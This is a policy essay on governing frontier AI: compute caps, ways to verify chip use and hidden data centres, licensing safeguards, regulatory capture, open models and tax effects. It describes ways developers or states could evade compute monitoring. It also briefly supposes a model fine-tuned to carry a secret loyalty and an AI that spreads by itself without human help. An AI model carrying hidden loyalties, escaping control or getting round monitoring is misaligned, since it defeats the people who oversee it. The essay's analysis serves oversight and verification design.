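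A cap on compute wouldn't stop progress either, as Finke acknowledges. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of capability every year. After five years, developers could get from the same permitted compute what would have taken

2^5 = 32

times as much at the start. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had a similar problem. It capped the number and size of battleships, so navies competed in cruisers instead. Members of an AI treaty who wanted to hold capability steady would have to keep lowering the cap, and they would argue about how far every time.

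### What the United States and China might accept

At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. His administration fears that binding rules would weaken American companies while China kept developing AI, according to Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026). Bessent calls America's lead the best defence against Chinese models that hackers use. The fear of cheating has a precedent. Boris Yeltsin later admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. This is a reason to insist on verification, but Trump's objection to any global regulation would rule that out too.

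China hasn't offered to slow down either. In Shenzhen, Xi reportedly spoke about control and security risks, not the pace of development, and Mail & Guardian notes that Beijing has strategic reasons to resist rules that others have shaped. A freeze on capability would lock in the American lead. A cap on compute might suit China better, since American export controls already limit its supply of advanced chips. Washington tightened those controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, so Chinese leaders could reasonably suspect that the next American proposal for restraint was another attempt to hold them back.

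Some observers conclude that only narrow deals on shared dangers are possible for now. The law professor Lee Jae-min (2026), in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, expects a comprehensive agreement to take years, if it comes at all, and thinks emergency safeguards may be the most that competing countries can agree on in the meantime. The autumn's results support his view. An accident that looks like an attack could hurt both the United States and China, and neither has to give up a model to prevent it.

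Narrow deals are also likely to leave out governments' misuse of AI at home. A Chinese official who fears an accidental war has reason to negotiate with Washington to prevent one, but neither government has much to gain from limits on how it watches its own citizens. Other countries can press for those limits through human rights law, but have little power to enforce them against China or the United States.

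Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and his co-author argue that technology companies' own warnings about AI justify urgent international legal efforts to regulate it (Koh and Walton, *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, 2026). El Espectador raises the possibility that the many existing principles on AI are becoming customary law, which can bind states that never signed a treaty. A rule becomes customary law only if states follow it in practice and believe that the law requires it. A state that objects consistently while the rule is forming can usually exempt itself from it, and the United States is already objecting.

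## How could anyone check that the rules are kept?

A state that signed an AI treaty and secretly broke it would be harder to deal with than one that objects to such treaties openly, as the United States does. The leading states suspect one another of being willing to cheat in this way.

Under domestic laws, regulators also have to trust the developer's report of how much compute a training run used. The EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical way to check the figure, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

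Verification is how outsiders check that a party keeps a rule. It determines how likely a violation is to be caught, and the deterrent effect of any fine depends on that likelihood. Verification matters even more between states, which can't fine each other.

### Why proposals start with chips

Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide, but a large training run needs a lot of equipment for a long time. Suppose a chip can do 10^15 operations a second and its owner gets useful work out of it 40% of the time, because chips often wait for data. In a day it completes

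0.4 × 10^15 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^19 operations

At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29 days on 100,000 chips. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a test in which a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, rated at 10.2 kilowatts, drew up to 8.4 kilowatts, or a little over one kilowatt per chip. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, which allows for cooling and networking, 100,000 chips draw about 150 megawatts, roughly as much as 120,000 American homes.

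Few firms can supply such a site. TSMC and ASML are a bottleneck in chip-making, and Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need. If those firms cooperated, officials could track every new chip.

A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective over time because better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the low end, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, one ninth as many, so a fixed threshold of 10^26 would miss it. Regulators can lower the threshold, but they then have to monitor much smaller sites. The table shows how long a site would need to reach the same capability if efficiency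 triples every year and the chips stay the same.

| Chips | Power | Today | In two years | In four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 150 megawatts | 29 days | 3 days | 9 hours |
| 10,000 | 15 megawatts | 289 days | 32 days | 4 days |
| 1,000 | 1.5 megawatts | 8 years | 322 days | 36 days |
| 100 | 0.15 megawatts | 79 years | 9 years | 357 days |

Today, a site with 1,000 chips is too small to raise concern about breaking a limit of 10^26 operations. Two years from now, the same site could need less than a year to train a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations today. Some proposed treaties are stricter from the start. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, the thresholds for outright training bans range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, and 1,000 chips can do 10^24 in 29 days.

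### What each method can show

Inspectors would have to keep track of new chips, find any that are already hidden, and make sure the chips they know about aren't used to break the rules. No method does all three. The readiness ratings in the table follow Ansari for hardware and inspections, Koopmanschap and Barten for satellites, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, for interviews and whistleblowers.

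| Method | What it can show | What it misses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns each new chip | Smuggled chips, and older chips that nobody declares | Needs engineering but no new science |
| Location check | Roughly where a chip is | What the chip is doing | Needs engineering but no new science |
| Inspection | How many chips a site has, and signs of tampering | Undeclared sites, and whatever happens between visits | Usable now |
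| Satellites and electricity records | Large data centres | Small sites | Usable now for large sites |
| Power sensors beside the chips | Whether chips are probably training a model | The exact amount of computing | Needs engineering to withstand cheating |
| Meters built into the chips | How much computing each chip does | Chips made without a meter | No working prototype |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects of any size | Projects with few or very loyal staff | Usable now |

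Cloud companies' billing records are another source, since they already show who rented how many chips and for how long. A national regulator could use them now. But they don't cover machines a developer owns, and a regulator couldn't detect a training run split among several cloud companies from one company's records alone.

### Registers and location checks

A register would give each chip an identity number and follow it from the factory to the scrapyard, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Chips that firms have already sold are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings that house only 15% of them. They think investigators could trace much of the remainder with more work, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. A million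 chips in one place could do 10^26 operations in three days, but they would be hard to hide because they would draw about 1,500 megawatts. A more realistic worry is that someone could hide a small part of them.

A location check uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted server sends the chip a puzzle that only that chip can solve, and times the reply. If the answer comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal can travel farther than that and back in that time. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

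The owner of a smuggled chip could disconnect it from the internet. Barnett therefore wants new chips to stop working unless they can prove their location. This rule would also help with export controls, but it would not affect the millions of chips already in use.

### Looking for hidden data centres

Data centres can be identified in satellite images mostly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100 chips gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre shipping container.

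The 10-megawatt limit is based on one public study. Its software recognized every data centre above that size in its sample and missed the four below it, so the true limit might be lower. Intelligence agencies may already do better.

Electricity records can help investigators find data centres, because a data centre draws nearly constant power day and night, while most businesses use less when they close. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough for investigators to check one by one. Small sites are harder to find, because a site with 100 chips uses about as much power as a mid-sized business, and there are millions of such businesses. Investigators also need the power company's cooperation, which a government with something to hide could block.

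All this assumes that the owner hasn't tried to hide the site. If the owner has, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, though they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. A determined state might therefore already be able to break a limit of 10^26 operations in secret, though with 10,000 chips it would have to keep the site hidden for most of a year.

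### Finding out what known chips are doing

Inspectors at a declared site can count the chips, check the seals and install cameras, but they can't see what the chips are computing. If a treaty banned large training runs but let companies keep running their existing models, inspectors would have to tell training from ordinary use.

The electric current a chip draws gives a good indication of whether it is training an AI model. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clipped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings. Their software distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy, even for previously unseen AI models.

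Software that learns from examples of cheating may miss new kinds of cheating. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead trained a monitor only on recordings of permitted work and had it flag everything else. On the test day it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But if the operator corrupts the recordings, the monitor can miss hidden training and give no sign that anything is wrong.

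Kimpson's experiment also used one chip and a model thousands of times smaller than a frontier model. A data centre runs many jobs at once. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) studies this situation, but so far with modelled power data, not measurements from a real site.

Working out how much computing a chip has done is harder than recognizing training, because the energy needed for each operation depends on settings that the operator controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that in the worst case a power meter alone couldn't rule out hidden work as large as the machine's whole declared capacity. Under the strictest extra checks, which included rerunning the declared work to compare its power use, the possible hidden share fell to about 6%, or the work of 6,000 chips in a data centre with 100,000.

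A tamper-proof meter inside every chip would give a more direct answer. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but its counters are meant for finding bugs, and Ansari considers them weak protection against an owner who wants to cheat. Better meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, by an estimate Ansari cites, and four more years to spread widely enough. If work began in January 2027, they would be in place between mid-2032 and early 2035. Ansari guesses that governments will lose the ability to insist on such features between about 2032 (the pessimistic case) and 2036 (the optimistic one), because chip-making and training will have spread too far.

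### People who talk

Interviews and whistleblowing need no new technology, and they can expose secret projects too small for satellites to find. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview plant staff. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests rewards modelled on those of the American financial regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Because an informant in a dictatorship would need more than money, the paper also proposes asylum for the informant's family.

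How well this works depends on how many people know the secret. Suppose each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 200 people, the chance that at least one reports it is

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

With 20 people, the chance that someone exposes a secret project is 18%. Real colleagues influence one another, and a state can choose them for loyalty or threaten their families, so the true chance could be much lower. The same AI that replaces a ruler's clerks and soldiers would also replace most of the engineers who might have exposed the project.

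Baker and colleagues recommend combining six kinds of verification, three based on technology and three on people, so that a cheater would have to defeat all of them. The three based on people are interviews, whistleblowers and national intelligence. A government can gather intelligence on a rival without the rival's consent, but it may struggle to convince anyone else if its accusation rests on secret evidence.

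### Why limits on research are harder to check

A limit on training compute becomes less effective as methods improve, so some treaty proposals would also restrict research into better methods. Such research leaves far fewer traces than a big training run. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of them had needed less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Eight chips draw about 12 kilowatts, about as much as a home electric car charger, and Scher knows of no way to reliably find every group of chips that size.

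Inspectors have some advantages. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a bigger, more visible site. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, which is few enough to interview. If the research became a crime, most companies and investors would give it up. Scher guesses research effort would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

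One of the most promising of the 28 mechanisms he lists is to look for the results of secret research instead of the research itself. Inspectors would review the code of every training run on monitored chips, and a method that nobody had published or declared would reveal a secret project. This wouldn't help if the project could also do its large training runs on hidden chips.

Companies that declare their research could have resident auditors, as every American nuclear power plant has had since 1978, or let an AI read their code and report only possible violations. Someone would first have to define the forbidden research, which Scher does not do. This could be difficult, because a technique that makes a medical model cheaper to train may do the same for a dangerous one.

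Inspectors would lose most of their advantages if AI could automate research. Today a secret project needs experts as well as chips, and experts can change their minds or talk to a journalist. Once AI can do their work, the project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model. Scher therefore suggests preventing the development and spread of such models, but the leading AI companies are already trying to build them.

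### Why misuse of a finished model is harder still

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run a copy. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Even a developer that deleted a dangerous model would find it hard to prove that it had done so, because training leaves many copies on different machines and nobody has a reliable way to show that none survives.

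Misuse is also hard to tell from ordinary use. A chip compiling dossiers on opposition politicians probably draws about as much power as one summarising medical records, so measuring its electrical current wouldn't reveal the difference. Inspectors would have to read the requests and answers. AI companies already use software to screen their customers' requests, but few governments would let foreigners read what their intelligence services ask a model. Sending logs to a domestic court is a more realistic check on officials than international inspections.

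Altering a finished model takes little compute too. Fine-tuning, or further training that adapts a model to a purpose, typically uses less than 1% of the compute of the original training, according to Ansari. Someone could probably add a secret loyalty this way without coming near a threshold designed for large training runs. Verifying compute is useful against a race to build stronger models, but it does little to stop rulers and executives from misusing the models they already have.

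### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett asks whether governments could still halt frontier AI if they one day wanted to. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have drafted a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence. He argues that governments should keep the option of a halt open even if nobody wants one now, because some developments would remove it permanently. He lists 15 developments and rates how easily governments could reverse each.

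| Reversing it would be | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Training methods keep getting more efficient; a new kind of AI needs far less training compute; a developer trains a catastrophically dangerous model; its weights get out; an AI that can survive without human help spreads by itself |
| Difficult | Existing chips spread too widely to trace; new factories appear that nobody tracks; developers learn to train across many small sites; limits on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; war or shifting alliances rule out a deal |
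| Possible | Operators learn to fool the monitoring; AI companies gain too much influence; states refuse inspections; nobody is willing to punish violations |

Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could do enormous harm, help substantially to build another model that could, or be modified to do either. By that definition, a model might be catastrophically dangerous just because it is very good at AI research. Once such a model exists, governments have to control every small group of chips that could run it, not only the large sites that could train it. He concludes that governments should prevent its training.

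He admits that nobody can say in advance where the point of no return lies, so he wants governments to act early. He recommends tracking chips, keeping chip-making concentrated in a few places, developing ways to monitor chips, monitoring AI capabilities, and building trust between the United States and China.

None of these steps would slow the improvement of training methods, which Barnett himself considers almost impossible to reverse. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. These models are perhaps a hundredth the size of a frontier model, but the methods are improving. Ansari cites a critic who thinks controlling AI compute would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic.

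Barnett's steps would probably preserve the ability to restrain AI for some years, not indefinitely. They may still be worth the money, since it costs little to track chips and test sensors compared with the data centres. His proposal to restrict small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips would be a greater burden, because universities and small companies would have to rent them from a few large cloud providers.

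### Can inspectors check without stealing or abusing what they learn?

A developer has good reason to keep inspectors out. An inspector who has seen its training code can use the ideas elsewhere, and a government will worry even more about its military data centres. Even a sensor can reveal secrets. Kimpson and colleagues cite research in which a chip's magnetic field revealed the design of the model running on it. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust, but their inspectors could not copy a missile nearly as easily as an AI inspector could copy a file.

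One technical reply is to give inspectors only fingerprints of the data. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device turns all the traffic into hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the data but don't reveal it. The developer keeps the original data. Inspectors then pick some hashes at random, and the developer has to send the matching data to a sealed facility, where computers check it without showing it to the inspectors.

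Random checks work well even when there is far too much data to examine. If the developer has falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 checks will find at least one false record with a probability of

1 − 0.999^3,200 ≈ 96%

The device also splits the light in the cable that carries the hashes, so the developer can confirm that nothing else is leaving. Neither side then has to trust a processor that the other could have tampered with. The device is only a design so far, though Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers. It would make it hard to send the results of hidden work out over the cables, but it wouldn't stop the work itself, and guards would still have to make sure that no other connection existed.

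Governments could also abuse the monitoring. A ruler could use a chip register to find out which universities and newspapers own powerful computers and then seize the computers. Some designs go beyond metering and make a chip stop working unless an authority keeps renewing its licence. Whoever controlled the licences could shut down another country's hospitals as well as its AI laboratories. One proposal would require a majority of a group of governments to consent, but nobody has worked out the details.

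Questioning scientists could turn into harassment. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee the interview, which would protect a Chinese scientist from American inspectors but not from Chinese officials. He also suggests having an international judge whom the host country has accepted approve searches.

Baker and colleagues would limit verification to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, which would exempt almost everyone. That exemption will be hard to keep as training becomes more efficient. One of the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare already sets the monitoring threshold at the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which many university departments could own.

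## Could the rules themselves put too much power in a few hands?

An office that can shut down chips, question scientists or refuse licences would be useful to the people it is meant to restrain. Critics of collective rules have four main worries. Big developers might write rules that suit themselves. People who would misuse a merged national or international project might gain control of it. The United States and China might decide for everyone else. And limits on open-weight models might leave the public dependent on a few companies.

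### Do the biggest developers write the rules?

Regulatory capture happens when companies gain control over the officials or rules that should restrain them. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column in The Alpena News, gives the example of America's Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could enter the market. In 40 years, the board never approved a new trunk carrier, or major long-distance airline.

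David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups. Amodei replied a week later that California's SB 53 exempts companies with yearly revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption (Amodei, 2025, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*). He slightly overstated the exemption, since smaller developers of frontier models must still report serious incidents.

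Suppose, as a rough figure, that complying with a frontier law costs $10 million a year. A start-up that builds an app on someone else's model pays nothing. A developer with $600 million in revenue pays 1.7% of its sales. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year last summer (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*), so it would pay about 0.015%. The thresholds therefore protect start-ups but not a challenger that has just crossed them, which is the company an established developer would most like to slow down.

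Even for that challenger, the law is a smaller obstacle than the cost of chips. Training a model with 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours, so the computing alone costs about $140 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour.

The charge is more serious against a licensing system, because an agency that can refuse permission can keep a rival out of the market. In August 2026 Sacks attacked the idea of "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. He predicted long queues for testing and an advantage for China. Kahn replies that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though they face plenty of rules. But Sacks was talking about approval for each new model, and restaurants don't need an inspector to approve each new dish.

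Two months later, the news site Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to halt the model, and no other federal official could do so. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

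This draft was lenient towards the companies it covered, including Anthropic, whereas Sacks had warned of rules so strict that only Anthropic could easily comply. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might even make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, also rated it below the FRONTIER Act, but he called it "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier developers had done.

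Publicity probably helped change Anthropic's position. Four days after the leak, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). By 30 November, Amodei wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed and companies to stay liable for harm even when they had followed the rules (InfoCom, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*, 2026). Democrats had won both houses of Congress in the meantime, which may also have contributed.

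### One project or several?

A government that distrusted the companies could take over development of the most advanced AI. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines plans to merge all Western work on AGI into a single project. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

| | One project | Several projects |
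|---|---|---|
| Racing within the West | Only between teams inside the project | More pressure to rush, though rules can reduce it and rivals may also compete on safety |
| Racing with China | Pooled chips could lengthen the American lead, but China might merge its own developers in response | A smaller lead, but less provocation |
| Theft of model weights | Fewer systems to guard, but a more tempting target | More systems to guard |
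| Who could expose a secret loyalty | Mostly the project's own staff | Experts at rival developers too |
| Public access to strong AI | As much as the project allows | Companies compete to sell good models |

A longer lead could reduce racing, because a country that is far ahead can slow down later without being overtaken. But a government that had merged its developers to beat China might find it politically harder to slow down. Forethought's best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power, though the researchers stress that they are very uncertain.

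Suppose each project has a 5% chance of coming under the control of someone who wants to seize power. With one project, the risk is 5%. With five independent projects, the chance that at least one goes bad is

1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23%

Several projects therefore make an attempt more likely, but the plotter would face four rivals with similar AI. Fewer projects are safer against a person who wants to start an epidemic, since that takes only one careless project, but more are safer against someone who wants to rule a country and so has to overpower everyone else.

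A government could try to limit a single project's power by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, and by forbidding the project to lobby or invest in the media. Forethought replies that a project could drop such limits without losing anything, whereas a company that stops selling good models loses its customers.

The invented scenario from 80,000 Hours shows how a project could also capture its overseers. In it, a council runs all American AI development. The leading company holds only three of the council's nine seats, but it supplies the council's AI advisers. When the president proposes to block a merger that would give the company control of 60% of AI computing, the council's economic models predict disaster and the proposal fails.

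Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether, after a very rapid burst of progress, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice without anyone having planned it. An international project would at least divide control among several governments. Forethought has discussed one based on Intelsat, a consortium that several countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Such a project would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure, not as a weapon. Shared ownership would make it harder for one government to take over the project by legal means, but the country hosting the data centres could still send soldiers to occupy them.

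Common rules could reduce racing among several developers without removing the rivals who might expose or resist an attempt to seize power. On present evidence, this approach looks safer than merging the developers, unless they prove impossible to regulate.

### Should the United States and China decide for everyone?

*AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, a column in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, objects that the two leading AI powers stayed out of the Call for Control and built "a private room for themselves". Their dialogue began with the risk of conflict, but it could become an attempt to set rules for the other 191 members of the United Nations. India has long worried that such rules would freeze the present gap in capability.

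A single government can restrict access to AI models on its own. American export controls led Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models from 12 June until 1 July 2026, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. No British voter or official had a say in the decision, and the British government later began to study how losing access to the best models would harm the country.

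The reply is that rules without China and the United States would achieve little. In *The AI power paradox*, Suleyman (2023) and the political scientist Ian Bremmer called them "the two players that matter most". Even if thirty other countries agreed on a perfect limit for training runs, the strongest models would still come from these two, which wouldn't be bound by it.

But the same essay argues that AI governance "can have no gaps", because a dangerous model can spread from anywhere. On that view, a deal between two countries isn't enough either. They would also need other countries' help to enforce it, since the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea make equipment, chips and memory that frontier training depends on.

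Smaller countries therefore have some leverage, and the competition between Washington and Beijing to sell AI abroad gives them more. The Tribune's columnist advises India to use that leverage now, while the two powers are still deciding what counts as an "incident" or a "capability threshold". It seems reasonable for the two governments that might go to war to handle emergency calls on their own, and for other countries to help write any rule they will have to obey.

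### Do open models keep the powerful in check?

According to Sacks, Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while Sacks thinks it is "too powerful to centralize". Open-weight models are the main way to distribute it. In a fiercely partisan column, *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, Wilcox (2026) praises them for letting small businesses innovate "without paying tribute to a handful of Silicon Valley gatekeepers".

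He has a point. A hospital that ran an open model on its own machines in June didn't have to worry about an American export order. If a company's assistant started slipping political advice into its answers, users could compare it with a model whose weights anyone can study.

How good a check this is depends on how far open models trail. In 2023 Suleyman and Bremmer expected open versions of the best language models to arrive two or three years after the originals. The gap is now much smaller. Judging by Epoch's index, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was about seven months behind the frontier when it came out in June 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3, another open-weight model, trailed Claude Fable 5 by five points in July. At the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, that is a gap of

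5 / 14 × 12 ≈ 4 months

Both figures date from the summer, and the leading companies have released stronger models since. The figures also exclude models that companies keep for internal use, so open models are probably further behind the best existing AI.

Having the same model doesn't give people the same power, either. Amodei pointed out in August that open models still need computing power to run. If each copy needs eight chips, a newspaper with eight chips can run one copy, while a company with 100,000 can run 12,500.

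Open release also permits misuse that nobody can undo. Within months of a frontier model's launch, a criminal gang may be able to download one nearly as good and remove its safeguards. Open models also let governments ignore a supplier's refusal. Mali's surveillance platform, for example, kept running on other models after it lost access to Claude. Open models are therefore a better check on companies than on governments.

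A total ban on open release would go too far, and an American ban would mostly remove American competitors, since many of the best open models are Chinese. A better rule would require each model to be tested for the most dangerous skills, such as help with biological weapons, before its developer publishes the weights. Models that passed could be released immediately. For hacking skills, a delay of some months might be enough, because defenders could use the model to repair their software first. But a delay would do little to reduce the danger from a model that can design a pathogen. Amodei says he favours rules that leave room for open-weight models while dealing with their specific risks, which fits this approach, though his company would gain commercially from stricter limits.

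### Safeguards for a licensing agency

Suppose a country with several frontier developers sets up a licensing agency. Everyone there needs a licence to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, or to release one. The president appoints a director, who writes the safety standards, chooses the inspectors and decides every case. Such an agency could be abused in at least five ways.

| Abuse | Safeguard |
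|---|---|
| The director rewrites a standard in order to refuse a licence to the president's critic | Separate bodies to write the rules, check compliance and judge cases |
| Established developers persuade one director after another to keep newcomers out | Fixed expiry dates |
| The president has a model halted because its maker wouldn't help to spy on his opponents | Appeal to the courts |
| A friend of the president quietly gets an exemption | Published decisions |
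| The agency's rules suit its own country's companies and ignore everyone else | Seats for citizens and for countries without AI companies |

A council would write the standards, a separate group of inspectors would test the models, and a separate tribunal would decide who gets a licence. The council couldn't change a standard that applied to a pending case. GZERO Media explains that Bremmer and Suleyman proposed three international bodies in 2023, one to establish facts about AI, one to prevent an arms race and one to manage disruption. Their plan divides the work by subject, so the body responsible for preventing an arms race might still write its own rules, check compliance and decide cases.

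The inspectors also need to be independent of the developers. Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, admits that the company hasn't yet worked out how to stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator. The imagined agency could solve much of this problem by collecting the fees itself and assigning evaluators at random.

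Personal ties matter as well as money. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* alleges that METR gets some funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Evaluators could declare such ties and stand aside from affected cases, as judges do.

**Expiry dates.** The agency's power to refuse licences would lapse after five years unless the legislature renewed it. Under that rule, Congress would have had to vote seven times to keep the Civil Aeronautics Board's powers in place for those 40 years, and would-be airlines could have made their case each time. The established companies would also lobby at every renewal. A deadlocked legislature could let the rules lapse by accident, so duties such as reporting incidents should continue without a vote.

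Cimino defends requiring a judge to approve any halt because the power is substantial and could be abused. thezvi replies that officials should take a dangerous model down first and argue about it later, since some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone. To guard against both abuse and delay, the agency could be allowed to halt a model for ten days on its own, after which only a judge could extend the order. If the halt was a mistake, the developer would lose ten days of sales from that model, or about 2.7% of a year's worth.

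The judge would also need a deadline. The Pentagon declared Claude a supply chain risk in March, and Anthropic waited until August and September for the main rulings. A company of Anthropic's size can survive six months of uncertainty, but a small developer with one model might not.

**Published decisions.** The tribunal would publish its reasons for each licence, refusal and exemption, leaving out details that would help someone build a weapon. If the tribunal treated two similar models differently, the losing developer and the press could ask why. The agency should also publish its waiting times, because a long wait can keep a newcomer out as effectively as a refusal. Suppose developers submit five models a month and inspectors can test four. After a year the backlog is 12 models, and the next applicant waits three months. Sacks's fear of long queues is reasonable, and the remedy is to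 hire more inspectors or raise the threshold.

Some members of the standards council could be citizens chosen by lot, like jurors. They would have no industry careers to protect, but they would depend on others for technical advice. In the 80,000 Hours scenario, the company needed only a minority of the council's seats because it controlled what the other members read. The citizens would therefore need their own expert staff, and computer systems that no licensed developer supplies.

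Few countries would let foreigners vote on their domestic rules. Other governments could still have the right to speak at the council, to get a published answer to their objections, and to be warned before the agency cut off a model their hospitals use. In an international agency, they could also vote. Changing the threshold might require a majority of all members and a majority of the members with frontier developers, so that neither the United States and China nor the remaining members could impose a change on the other group.

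None of these safeguards would stop a president who ignored court orders, or who moved the best models into a military programme outside the agency's reach. The law should therefore require government projects to get licences too, and judges with security clearance should hear the secret cases.

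## How could the gains from AI be shared within a country?

A licensing agency can stop a dangerous model without changing who profits from the safe ones. Most households live mainly on wages, and rich countries raise much of their revenue by taxing wages. If AI did the work that people are now paid to do, the income from it would go to the owners of the models, the chips and the businesses that use them.

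A hypothetical call centre has 100 employees who each earn $40,000 a year. It replaces 80 of them with an AI service that costs $800,000 a year. Wages fall by $3.2 million, the AI company gains $800,000 in sales, and the call centre's owners keep the other $2.4 million. A government that taxed those wages at 25% loses $800,000. A 21% tax on the owners' extra profit recovers only about $500,000, and the government may have to support 80 people without jobs. Competition might force the owners to cut prices, which would pass some of the gain to customers. The 80 workers may also find other jobs, as displaced workers usually have in the past, unless AI can do those jobs too.

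The economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, warn that AI could erode taxes on wages and later on consumption, just when the need for redistribution is greatest. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) restates their formula for the most that a tax on wages can raise, as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks in response to the tax. If ε is 0.5, a tax on wages can raise at most 46% of GDP when capital's share is 40%, 26% when it is 70%, and under 10% when it is 90%. Reaching these ceilings would take tax rates above 75%, so no government comes close. But even an extreme tax on wages raises less as their share of income falls.

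### Has AI begun to replace workers?

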